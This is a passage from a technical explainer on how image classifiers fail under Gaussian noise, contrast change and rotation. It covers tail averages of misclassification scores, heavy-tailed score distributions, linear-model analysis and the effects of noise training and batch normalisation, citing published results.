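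In the 1,000-image example, if there are two classes, moving an image from −0.9 to −0.92 takes a change of 0.23 in the logit score. Moving it from −0.9 to +0.9 takes 5.9, about 25 times as much. An image that was already wrong at +0.2 needs a change of only 2.5 to reach +0.9. Because the two sets of scores aren't matched image by image, they don't show whether the corruption made 40 existing errors worse or turned 40 confidently correct predictions into confident errors while correcting some old ones.

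A corruption can also have the opposite effect to the one claimed. If the 950 correct images had moved from −0.9 to −0.6 and the 50 errors had stayed at 0.2, the mean would have risen from −0.845 to −0.56, a far larger change than before. The error rate and the average of the worst 5% would not have changed.

### High severity moves the whole distribution

At high severity, failures are too common to be confined to the tail of the score distribution. Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with uniform noise, which adds an independent random number to each pixel value. That number was between about ±8/255 for the mild noise, and the limits were roughly three times as wide for the strong noise. They trained some of the networks on noisy images and one on adversarial perturbations.

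| Training | Accuracy, clean | Mild noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% |
| With mild noise | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% |
| With strong noise | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% |
| Adversarial | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% |

These accuracies set a lower bound on the mean score. A correct prediction scores at least −1 and a wrong one scores above 0, so the mean can't be lower than minus the accuracy. Under strong noise, the ordinary network's mean score was therefore at least −0.576. If its mean on clean images was close to the example's −0.845, which is plausible at 92.9% accuracy, the mean rose a great deal. The worst 5% of cases were all errors, and errors outside that tail made up another 37% of all cases.

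The same noise barely affected the network trained on it, which was slightly more accurate on strongly noisy pictures than on clean ones. Whether a severity counts as high therefore depends on the network as well as the pictures. Training on noise also made this network 5 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures than the ordinary network.

Strong noise does produce confident errors. Kalita and Singh also tested 14 networks trained directly on CIFAR-10 on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C. Across four kinds of noise, including Gaussian, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38. Since confidence can't exceed 1, average accuracy was at most 62%. The gap also sets a minimum for the average confidence of the errors. If half of the predictions were wrong, the wrong ones would have had an average confidence of at least 0.76.

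In the mild tests, few labels changed, and there is little reason to expect the new errors to be confident. The noise in CIFAR-10-C produced confident predictions, but also errors on more than a third of the pictures. The tail claim requires errors that are both confident and rare. Such errors may occur at severities in between, but these results don't establish that they do.

### Heavy-tailed distributions

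Saying that the tail contains the failures is different from saying that the distribution is heavy-tailed. The second statement concerns how quickly extreme values become rarer. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, call a variable heavy-tailed if its exceedance probability falls like a power:

$$\Pr(X > x) = L(x)\,x^{-\beta}$$

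Here $L$ is a function that changes very slowly for large $x$, and $\beta > 0$ is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. With $\beta = 3$ and constant $L$, doubling the threshold always makes an exceedance eight times rarer. For a Gaussian variable, doubling the threshold from two to four standard deviations makes an exceedance about 700 times rarer, and doubling it again reduces the probability by a far larger factor.

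The probability score can't be heavy-tailed because it never exceeds 1, but it can still have a bad tail, as in the 1,000-image example. The logit score has no preset limit and can be heavy-tailed, at least approximately, over the range observed in tests. (Strictly, a fixed network also has a largest possible logit when all pixel values lie between 0 and 1.) Softmax shrinks the differences between high logit scores. With two classes, logit scores of 5 and 10 become probability scores of 0.987 and 0.9999.

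Gaussian noise on a single picture doesn't by itself give the logit scores a heavy tail. If the network has a Lipschitz constant, large deviations of the logit score are about as rare as those of a Gaussian variable, or rarer. A heavy tail then has to come from differences between pictures or from a heavy-tailed corruption.

Evidence from clean pictures supports the first source. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) computed class scores for ImageNet pictures with 15 vision networks by comparing each picture's internal representation with the average representation of every class, which gives a close substitute for the network's own logits. They standardised the scores and fitted a power law to the right tail of their density. The exponents ranged from 3.7 to 19.3, with 4.6 for ResNet-50. Since the exceedance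 probability falls one power more slowly than the density, these correspond to tail indices of 2.7 to 18.3.

Heavy tails mattered because an unusually high score for a single wrong class is enough to cause an error. A theory that treated the scores as Gaussian predicted an average accuracy of 87.6% for these networks, but the actual average was 81.2%. Avidan and colleagues largely corrected the prediction by assuming a wider spread of scores, and the correction was generally largest where the tails were heaviest.

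However, a heavier tail did not mean lower accuracy. ConvNeXt-B, with an exponent of 4.0, was the most accurate of the 15 networks at 94.3%. DINOv3 ViT-S, which had the lightest tail, was the least accurate at 70.6%. These exponents describe the scores of individual classes on clean pictures, so they don't show how noise, contrast change or rotation would alter the tail of the misclassification score.

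Kishida gives an example of the second source, heavy-tailed variation in the input. She compared the average of the worst 20% of margins for the digit classifier from the previous section under several input distributions. This average was clearly positive for uniform and normal variation, and smaller but still positive for lognormal, Weibull and power-law variation. It was negative only under the heavy-tailed t-distribution, although measures of the centre of the margin distribution still looked acceptable.

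Some researchers use "heavy-tailed" more loosely for bounded scales. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) graded the errors of 21 language models from 0 to 4 and called a distribution heavy-tailed if it fell off more slowly than an exponential one. Two of the models had the same error rate, 58.6%, but in the fitted tails each additional point of severity made errors 4.5 times rarer for one and 13 times rarer for the other. These slopes are hard to interpret, though, because across the 21 models they were almost unrelated to the observed share of errors that were severe (a rank correlation of 0.13), and their relation to model size changed sign depending on where the tail was set to begin.

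### Failures spread over all images or confined to a few

Like a single failure probability, the score distribution can hide whether every image fails occasionally or a few images always fail. Suppose that one classifier fails on 5% of draws for every image, while another fails on every draw for 5% of the images and never for the rest. If each failure scores +0.9 and each success −0.9, both classifiers have an error rate of 5% and a mean score of −0.81. When all scores are pooled, the worst 5% average 0.9 for both classifiers, so the tail average does not distinguish them either.

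To tell them apart, the calculation has to keep the images separate, and then the order of the steps matters:

| Calculation | Every image fails on 5% of draws | 5% of images fail on every draw |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all scores | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Average of the worst 5% of all scores | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean score per image, then average over the worst 5% of images | −0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average of the worst 5% of draws per image, then mean over images | 0.90 | −0.81 |

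The classifier that occasionally fails on everything is worse by the measure in the last row, but the classifier that always fails on a few images is worse by the measure in the row above it. *PRBench* describes a training method based on the calculation in the last row, with a training loss in place of the score.

The appropriate order depends on how the system is used. A majority vote over several photographs helps only the first classifier. But if a single failure is enough to cause harm, the first classifier is riskier under repeated exposure, because over 20 draws it fails at least once on 64% of the images, while the second fails on only 5%.

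Real networks lie between the two extremes of the thought experiment. Wang and colleagues tested the network trained with mild noise and the adversarially trained one, estimating how often each network classified each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under that noise. For each network, more than 80% of the pictures were almost never misclassified. The network trained with noise failed on 7.6% of noise draws overall, so it must have failed on more than 38% of draws, on average, for the remaining pictures, which made up less than a fifth of the total.

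The adversarially trained network classified nearly every picture either always correctly or always incorrectly. The network trained with noise classified many pictures correctly only some of the time, and its better overall accuracy came from those partial successes. The result supports the idea that failures concentrate in a minority of pictures, but it covers only one mild type of noise and doesn't show how confident the networks were when they failed. Many of the failures may also have been errors without any noise, since accuracy on clean pictures was almost the same.

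### How few images a tail average rests on

The worst 5% of 1,000 images are 50 images, and the worst 1% are ten. Even with the full CIFAR-10 test set, the worst 0.1% are only ten pictures. For $n$ independently sampled images, the standard error of the tail average is roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{sd}\big(\max(S - q_{1-\varepsilon},\, 0)\big)}{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}$$

For the corrupted images in the example, the excess over 0.2 is 0.7 in 4% of cases and zero otherwise. Its standard deviation is 0.137, which gives the tail average a standard error of about 0.09, roughly seven times the mean score's 0.012. The tail average is still the better detector here, because it changed by 0.56 while the mean changed by only 0.02.

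If five of the 50 clean errors were labelling mistakes with scores of 0.95 instead of 0.2, the average of the worst 5% would rise from 0.20 to 0.275, while the mean would rise by less than 0.004. Estimating a tail index is even harder because it requires assumptions about the shape of the tail beyond the observed data. Birghila and colleagues call it "notoriously difficult".

Measuring the worst images takes both many images and many random draws of each. With 100 images and 10,000 draws of each, a test yields a million scores, but the worst 5% of images are still only five. With too few draws, a test can report a group of vulnerable images that doesn't exist. Suppose every image truly fails on 5% of draws and the test makes 20 draws of each. Some images will fail three or four times by chance, and the 5% of images with the most failures will show an average failure rate of about 17%. With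 10,000 draws per image, that average falls to about 5.4%.

In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) needed around 10,000 draws per picture before their estimates settled, for networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Doing this for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures would take 100 million network evaluations for each severity. One draw per picture is usually enough to estimate the overall average, as noted in the introduction, and Wang and colleagues found the same in practice. For a test with only 100 pictures, they gave more draws to the pictures whose results varied most, which made the estimated average somewhat more stable for the same number of evaluations.

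## Gaussian noise: many small changes that add up to a spread

Gaussian noise makes many small changes to the pixels. Most of these changes cancel when a classifier adds up the evidence for a class, and the remainder scatters the misclassification score around its value for the clean image. For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the exact size of that scatter.

### One rival class

A linear classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixel values, $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. With only one wrong class $r$, the score is

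$$s(x) = v \cdot x + b_r - b_y, \qquad v = w_r - w_y$$

Noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ adds $\sigma\, v \cdot \varepsilon$ to the score. This is a sum of independent Gaussian terms with mean zero, so their variances add up and

$$s(x + \sigma\varepsilon) \sim N\big(s(x),\ \sigma^2\|v\|^2\big)$$

The mean score stays the same. The standard deviation, or spread, is $\tau = \sigma\|v\|$, the noise level times the length of the weight difference. A picture with a clean margin of $m$ fails when the noise raises the score by more than $m$, which has probability $\Phi(-m/\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a margin of 4, the formula gives these results:

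| Spread | Mean logit score | Average of the worst 5% of draws | Failure probability | Share of confident errors | Mean probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −1.9 | 0.00003 | 0.0000002 | −0.94 |
| 2 | −4 | 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.005 | −0.86 |
| 4 | −4 | 4.3 | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.64 |

The spread causes every failure, and doubling the noise from the first row to the second makes failure about 700 times more likely. The claim that noise causes harm through the tail is exactly true for logits here, but only roughly true for probabilities, because softmax squeezes very low scores together. An upward change in the logit score therefore changes the probabilities more than an equal downward one, and the mean rises from its clean value of −0.96.

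The share of errors that are confident also rises with the noise, from about one in 200 at a spread of 1 to a quarter at a spread of 2 and almost two thirds at a spread of 4. Mild noise therefore causes mostly narrow errors, and confident errors become common only once errors in general are common.

Noise can also correct a wrong prediction. If the clean score is +4 and the spread is 2, the classifier gets the picture right on 2.3% of noise draws.

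### Many rivals, clipping and normalisation

With more than two classes, the score depends on whichever rival is highest, which raises its mean. Suppose nine rivals all trail the true class by 4 and the noise in each logit is independent and equally strong. If the difference between any two logits has a spread of 2, the mean score rises from −4 to about −1.9, and the failure probability is at most nine times the value in the table. This is an extreme case because all nine rivals are equally close to the true class, and rivals far behind the leading one add almost nothing.

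Han and colleagues give an exact formula for the chance that a linear classifier with many classes stays correct under Gaussian noise. It is a multivariate normal probability with one dimension for each wrong class, and the dimensions are correlated because every wrong class is compared with the same true class. For a neural network, they apply the formula to a linear approximation around the picture. They also prove that, as the number of pixels grows, other kinds of noise give the same result if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and no small group of pixels dominates the sum.

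Clipping adds a bias. If 600 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit are black and $\sigma$ is 0.2, clipping brightens each black pixel by 0.08 on average. These shifts all have the same sign, so they form a change of length $0.08 \times \sqrt{600} \approx 2.0$ in a fixed direction. The random part of the clipped noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.12 along that direction. If the classifier is sensitive to an even brightening of the background, clipping can matter more than the randomness.

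Most networks replace negative internal signals with zero, so noise that averages zero at the input can still raise the average signal in later layers.

Many networks also contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each internal signal and divide by a standard deviation. At test time, both values normally come from the training pictures. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) explains that keeping these values fixed makes predictions repeatable but causes problems when the input distribution changes. For example, a filter whose weights have length 2 turns pixel noise of 0.1 into signal noise of 0.2. If the clean signal had a standard deviation of 0.1, the noisy signal has a standard deviation of 0.22, and after normalisation it varies more than twice as much as the signals the later layers were trained on.

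One remedy is to recompute the means and standard deviations from corrupted pictures, which requires no labels or retraining. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, found that a sample of about 32 pictures was enough for a large improvement. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%, averaged over all corruptions, not just noise. However, *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) points out that such tests had not covered cases where the type of corruption changes during use.

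### Long noise, short component

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value has a total length of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 39$, and this length hardly varies from draw to draw. The noise's component along any one direction chosen in advance is typically only 0.1, because its length is spread over all 150,528 directions.

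A linear classifier with two classes responds to a single direction, that of $v$. Its decision boundary lies at a distance of $D = m/\|v\|$ from the picture, so the failure probability is $\Phi(-D/\sigma)$. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this relation in reverse, to find the distance from the error rate $\mu$ under noise:

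$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 misclassifies an image on 1% of noise draws at $\sigma = 0.1$, its decision boundary is 0.23 away from the image. The noise has a length of about 5.54, or about 24 times that distance. Even a low error rate under noise therefore implies that a much smaller change in the right direction would also cause an error.

Ford and colleagues tested whether neural networks follow this relation. For each test picture, they found the noise level that gives a 1% error rate and ran an attack to find the nearest error. Most pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lay close to the line for a linear classifier. A network trained on adversarial perturbations deviated the most, with boundaries farther away than the formula predicts.

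They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which requires no assumption about the boundary's shape. If the error rate under noise is $\mu$, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy pictures lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The inequality doesn't limit how far the clean picture is from an error.

Confidence in the wrong class can rise quickly beyond the decision boundary. In one CIFAR-10 example, the network gave the true class a probability of 99.9995% on the clean picture. An attack found an error at a distance of 0.12, where the wrong class had a probability of 61%. Moving 0.07 farther in the same direction raised this to 99%. At the example's noise level, $\sigma = 0.05$, the total distance of 0.19 is 3.8 standard deviations. If confidence depended only on this direction, about one noise draw in 14,000 would produce an error this confident,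 compared with one in 35 at $\sigma = 0.1$.

### The square root of the dimension

When $\sigma$ equals the distance $D$ to a flat boundary, 16% of draws cross it. The noise then has a length of about $\sqrt{d}\,D$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. This is the basis of the well-known result that random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the nearest adversarial change before it often causes errors. For a 224-by-224 colour picture, $\sqrt{d}$ is 388. The exact factor depends on the failure probability, and for 1% failures it is $0.43\sqrt{d}$, or about 167.

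*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an early version of this result for linear classifiers. In one example with 2,500 dimensions, the tolerated random noise was at least 15 times as large as the adversarial change. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to curved boundaries and also considers an attacker who can search only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. This attacker needs a change about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as the smallest possible one, so access to a random 1% of the dimensions reduces the factor to 10.

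Their theorem requires the boundary between two classes to be nearly flat. For the bounds to hold with 80% probability for an attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions of a 224-by-224 colour picture, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least about 550 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction, it must be at least about 800 million times the distance. Nobody can realistically check this for a large network, so for purely random noise the theorem is more an explanation than a guarantee.

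Fawzi and colleagues measured the ratio for four networks on 1,000 pictures each. For perturbations limited to 1% of the dimensions, the ratio averaged 1.04 to 1.10 times the predicted value. They did not report it for single random directions, the case closest to ordinary noise.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, cover Gaussian noise directly, including noise that is correlated between pixels or stronger in some of them. If $\Sigma$ is the noise's covariance matrix, scaled so that the average squared length is 1, the factor is of the order of

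$$\frac{\|v\|}{\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,v\|}$$

This equals $\sqrt{d}$ for independent, equally strong noise. It can be far smaller if the noise is concentrated in directions that matter to the classifier. The $\sqrt{d}$ result for uneven noise therefore assumes both that the boundary is locally almost flat and that $v$ is a typical direction with no special relation to the noise.

The assumption partly failed in a test with VGG-19, an older ImageNet network. Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to nearly white pixels and measured how much it took to change 15% of predictions. Across 30,000 pictures, the factor mostly lay between $\tfrac12\sqrt{d}$ and $2\sqrt{d}$, as predicted, but it was higher for some pictures with many white pixels. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so their positions are related to the features the network detects.

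### Accuracy and uncertainty as the noise grows

The failure rate $\Phi(-m/\tau)$ follows an S-shaped curve as the spread $\tau$ grows. Failures are very rare while the spread is well below the margin $m$, increase fastest when the spread is about 0.7 times the margin, and level off towards 50% for two classes.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measured curves of this kind. One of their networks classified 97.9% of 1,000 clean MNIST digits correctly. They added noise in 100 steps and tracked the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, scaled from 0 to 1. At each step, they estimated a limit that the score stays below with 95% probability.

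At $\sigma = 0.15$, the limit was double the clean score of 0.0137. The curve began to bend upwards at about 0.19, was steepest at 0.40 and then levelled off. These values of $\sigma$ are multiples of each pixel's own standard deviation, so a pixel that never varies receives no noise, and the values can't be compared directly with noise levels elsewhere.

Levene and Harris also added noise to only a random quarter of the pixels. In the linear model, this produces the same spread as noise half as strong on all pixels, so the doubling point should move from 0.15 to 0.31. It moved to 0.46, so the network tolerated sparse noise better than the linear model predicts.

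The Brier score doesn't show how confident a network is when it is wrong. At $\sigma = 1$, the fitted limit is about 0.40. A network that was completely certain of a wrong digit 40% of the time and otherwise perfect would score 0.40, but a network that gave all ten digits equal probability would score 0.45, almost the same.

Networks with nearly equal accuracy on clean pictures can differ greatly under noise. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) compares two classifiers designed to report their own uncertainty, each built from three small networks. The Bayesian one treats its weights as uncertain and averages predictions over 20 random draws of them. The evidential one estimates how densely the training pictures of each class surround a new picture and treats this density as evidence for the class. Neither was trained on corrupted pictures.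 The noise test added Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ to 2,000 MNIST digits and then clipped the pixel values.

| Classifier | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | AUC for telling noisy from clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 97.5% | 90.3% | 0.788 |
| Evidential | 98.1% | 47.9% | 0.934 |

The evidential classifier lost half its accuracy, although its uncertainty values were better at identifying noisy pictures. A system could use these values to reject noisy pictures as a group. The test did not measure whether they also separate right from wrong predictions among the noisy pictures.

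The difference was specific to noise. When Caprio and colleagues shifted the digits by three pixels or covered their centres, the evidential classifier was slightly more accurate than the Bayesian one. Outdated stored values are a plausible cause, because only the evidential networks used batch normalisation, but the two classifiers also differed in their outputs and training, and Caprio and colleagues did not isolate the reason. Noise at this level is not always so damaging. An ordinary MNIST network tested by Ford and colleagues was still 96.9% accurate at $\sigma = 0.3$. In *Single Pixel Image Classification using an Ultrafast Digital Light Projector* (2026), which used digits reduced to pure black and white, accuracy dropped sharply at $\sigma = 1.0$, the strongest of three noise levels.

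The file format of the test pictures can affect accuracy as much as the noise does. Ford and colleagues took an ImageNet network trained on noisy pictures and tested it at the highest noise level of ImageNet-C. It was right 57% of the time when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% on the benchmark's saved files, which use JPEG compression. In one example, compression changed the prediction from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%. Published ImageNet-C results for noise therefore partly measure the effect of compressing noisy pictures.

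### What training on noisy pictures changes

The simplest defence is to add fresh noise to the training pictures. Randomized smoothing, a method for certifying predictions, usually relies on networks trained this way. In the linear model, this training can help by increasing the margin or by shortening $v$, which reduces the spread.

Ford and colleagues trained networks at several noise levels and tested each at its own level:

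| CIFAR-10: noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy | ImageNet: noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 94.8% | 0.1 | 73.9% |
| 0.075 | 90.4% | 0.2 | 70.9% |
| 0.15 | 77.5% | 0.4 | 65.2% |
| 0.25 | 62.2% | 0.8 | 54.0% |

The ImageNet networks tolerated far stronger noise per pixel. This fits the linear explanation, because more of the noise averages out when an object covers more pixels. On CIFAR-10, the network at $\sigma = 0.25$ was right on 99.4% of noisy training pictures but only 62.2% of noisy test pictures, so its ability to recognise pictures through noise carried over poorly to new ones.

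The remaining failures were spread across many pictures. A network trained and tested at $\sigma = 0.1$ misclassified about 40% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures on at least one noise draw in 1,000.

Training on noise can also reduce the most confident errors. Wang and colleagues trained MNIST networks with a cross-entropy loss that weighted the digit 8 a hundred times as heavily as other digits. Under noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, the network trained without noise had an average loss several orders of magnitude higher than the network trained with noise, so the network trained without noise must sometimes have given the true digit almost no probability. The noise-trained network had a lower loss on noisy test digits than the other network did on clean ones.

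With very strong training noise, by contrast, a network's average outputs closely match those of a classifier that compares a picture with the average picture of each class, as *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) shows. The difference between a picture's squared distances to two class averages is a linear function of its pixels, so the calculation for linear classifiers applies to this limiting case. Accuracy on clean pictures falls as the training noise increases.

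Researchers have disagreed about whether training on noise helps with other corruptions. *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* cites several studies that found no benefit for corruptions absent from training, and a later study that found a benefit for some of them. Ford and colleagues' results show why both can be right. Training an ImageNet network with noise of up to $\sigma = 0.4$ raised its accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40% to 68%, averaged over the five severities, and on JPEG compression from 56% to 64%, but lowered its accuracy on reduced contrast from 45% to 39%.

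The drop in accuracy was much larger on CIFAR-10. At the strongest contrast reduction, an ordinary network was right 86% of the time, while one trained with noise of up to $\sigma = 0.1$ was right only 19% of the time. This is probably because a network trained on noise learns to ignore faint differences between pixels, and reducing the contrast makes all the differences faint.

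## Contrast change and rotation: errors along a single dial

Unlike Gaussian noise, a contrast change or a rotation depends on only one number, the factor $c$ or the angle $\theta$. A program can therefore step through the whole range, compute the misclassification score at each setting and plot it as a curve. The classifier fails wherever the curve lies above zero.

### From a failing range to a failure probability

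Suppose a classifier fails on a picture only between 27 and 30 degrees. If all angles from −30 to 30 degrees are equally likely, the failing range covers 3 of the 60 degrees, so the failure probability is 5%. The same curve gives other results under other distributions. Angles within ±10 degrees never cause a failure, and normally distributed angles with a standard deviation of 10 degrees cause one 0.2% of the time. In general,

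$$q(x) = \int_{\theta:\, s(\theta) > 0} p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

where $s(\theta)$ is the score at angle $\theta$ and $p(\theta)$ is the probability density of the angles.

The height of the curve determines how bad the failures are. Suppose the logit score stays at −4 from −30 to 25 degrees and then rises by 2 per degree, reaching 0 at 27 degrees and 6 at 30. Over uniform angles within ±30 degrees, the mean score is −3.6, hardly above −4, but the average of the worst 5% is 3. With two classes, an error passes the 0.5 threshold for confident errors if the logit score exceeds $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, which happens at 4.1% of the angles.

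A real test covers only some of the angles. Engstrom and colleagues used 31 angles, 2 degrees apart. In the example, two of them (28 and 30 degrees) fall in the failing range, so the estimate is 6.5% instead of 5%. A failing range narrower than 2 degrees can fall between two tested angles and be missed. This seems to be rare, because *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* found that a much finer grid of 7,500 combinations of angle and shift lowered the measured worst-case accuracy only slightly.

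### Contrast change in a linear classifier

A contrast change mixes a picture $x$ with a flat grey image $\bar{x}$, in which every pixel has the picture's mean value:

$$x' = c\,x + (1-c)\,\bar{x}$$

In a linear classifier with two classes, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. It therefore mixes in the same proportions:

$$s(x') = c\,s(x) + (1-c)\,s(\bar{x})$$

As $c$ falls from 1 to 0, the score moves in a straight line from the picture's score to the grey image's score. If the picture scores −4 and the grey image +1, the line is $s = 1 - 5c$. The score is −1 at $c = 0.4$, reaches zero at $c = 0.2$ and never exceeds +1. For a picture with margin $m$ and a grey image with a positive score $g$, errors begin below

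$$c^* = \frac{g}{g+m}$$

If the grey image has a negative score, no reduction in contrast causes an error.

The grey score also limits how confident the errors can be. A logit score of +1 corresponds to a probability score of 0.46, so the picture in the example never produces a confident error at the 0.5 threshold. With a grey score of +4, errors would begin at $c = 0.5$ and the probability score could reach 0.96.

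With more than two classes, the score is the highest of several such lines, one for each wrong class. The resulting curve can only bend upwards, so it still can't rise above the higher of its two end points. If the classifier is right at full contrast, any contrast factors between 0 and 1 at which it fails lie in one unbroken range next to 0.

The claim about the tail fails badly for contrast change. If all contrast factors between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the mean score in the example rises from −4 to −1.5, while the average of the worst 5% is only 0.9. Lower contrast moves every score towards the grey score, so the average changes a lot even though the errors stay within a narrow range.

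### Deep networks: bias terms, normalisation and saturation

In a deep network the score need not follow a straight line, partly because most layers add constants, called bias terms, to their signals. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proves that a network without bias terms keeps its prediction when every pixel value shrinks by the same factor. Convolutions, pooling and the step that sets negative signals to zero all pass this factor on unchanged. The logits therefore shrink by the same factor, which has the same effect as raising the softmax temperature and leaves their order unchanged.

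Shrinking all pixel values reduces a picture's contrast and also darkens it. The score moves towards the score for a black image, which is zero in a network without bias terms. The proof doesn't apply to contrast changes that keep the mean brightness, such as those in ImageNet-C.

Ordinary networks with bias terms lost accuracy at very different rates in the same study:

| Pictures and network | Factor 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
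|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 88.1% | 87.1% | 79.5% | 65.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), convolutional | 89.1% | 67.1% | 24.2% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 67.6% | 19.9% | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 66.7% | 47.3% | 21.8% |

The versions without bias terms kept their accuracy at every factor. On ImageNet this was 73.8%, which is 1.6 percentage points lower than the ordinary network scored on unchanged pictures. At the smallest factors, the ordinary networks fell to 10% on Fashion-MNIST and 0.1% on ImageNet, which is what a network scores if it gives every picture the same label. Ordinary networks trained on darkened pictures matched the versions without bias terms at factors from 0.25 to 0.01, but they still did poorly at 0.001 and below.

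The proof also fails for networks with batch normalisation, because the stored mean and standard deviation don't shrink with the signal. Suppose an internal signal normally has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A factor of 0.25 reduces these to 0.125 and 0.05. After normalisation with the stored values, the signal has a mean of about −1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so it varies too little, whereas noise makes it vary too much. If the next step sets negative values to zero, it removes almost all of the signal. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation from the darkened pictures cancels the factor, because both shrink with the signal. Geng and colleagues instead removed the batch normalisation layers from small networks and used alternatives in larger ones.

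Raising the contrast saturates some pixels. Pixel values can't go below 0 or above 1, so pixels that are already very dark or very bright stop changing while the others continue. Even a linear classifier can then fail. Suppose its score for flat grey is 0, and a picture with a mean brightness of 0.5 has two groups of pixels that matter. The pixels at 0.9 contribute −4 to the score and the pixels at 0.6 contribute +3, for a total of −1. At $c = 1.25$ the brighter group reaches 1, and its contribution stops at −5. The other group's contribution keeps growing, so errors begin at $c \approx 1.67$ and become very confident, with the score reaching +10 at $c = 5$. Lowering the contrast causes no errors in this classifier.

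Measurements of strongly raised contrast are scarce. Reduced contrast appears to do less damage than noise to recent networks. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representations, tested CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, on pictures altered by the 19 ImageNet-C corruptions. It left out the fifth and highest severity level, which often hides the object. At the fourth level, only Gaussian noise and shot noise (the grain of pictures taken in poor light) lowered accuracy consistently across versions of CLIP. This comparison depends on how strong the benchmark makes each corruption at that level, and it covers only accuracy, not confidence.

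### Training on corruptions: the FunnyBirds study

A study of computer-generated birds looked at errors among confident predictions. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, used FunnyBirds, a collection with 50 classes that differ in the combination of five body parts, such as the beak and tail. They trained a ResNet-18 on 12,000 pictures and tested it on 2,500 others under nine conditions:

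- Gaussian noise with $\sigma$ = 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16
- blur with a radius of 1, 2 or 3 pixels
- contrast reduced towards the image mean by a factor of 0.6, 0.4 or 0.25

Ngo and colleagues ranked the predictions by confidence, kept a share from the top and called the error rate among them the risk. The same network, trained only on clean pictures, had a risk of 21.2% in one comparison and 2.3% in another. After training on corrupted pictures, the risk was 0.1%. These figures make the gain look clearer than it was, because each refers to a different share of the predictions.

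The AUC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how many predictions a system keeps. It rose from 0.844 to 0.944, so a wrong prediction outranked a right one in 5.6% of pairs instead of 15.6%. Part of this gain may come from longer training, since the second network went through the pictures five times and the first only three. Accuracy on clean pictures also rose, from 70.9% to 73.5%.

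These accuracies are close to the maximum that the pictures allow. About a third of the test birds lack a body part. The visible parts identify a single class for only 30% of these incomplete birds, compared with 97% of complete ones. Even a classifier that identified every visible part correctly could be certain of the class in only about 74% of the pictures. Any classifier will make some errors on the rest, however it is trained, so it matters whether its confidence is low when it makes them.

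Ngo and colleagues also tested a system that processes each body part from its own crop. Given the true outlines of the parts, it had a risk of 0.0% under corruption. The risk rose to 19.7% when a trained network found the parts in the corrupted picture, so much of the apparent robustness had come from outlines that the corruption couldn't affect. Training on corrupted pictures and on the imperfect outlines brought the risk back to 0.0% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 72.3% to 67.1%.

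Half of the training pictures in the final version had one of the three corruption types, at strengths up to those in the test. The study therefore doesn't show whether this training helps against other corruptions. Its results are also averages over the nine conditions, with no separate figure for contrast.

### Why the rotation curve is irregular

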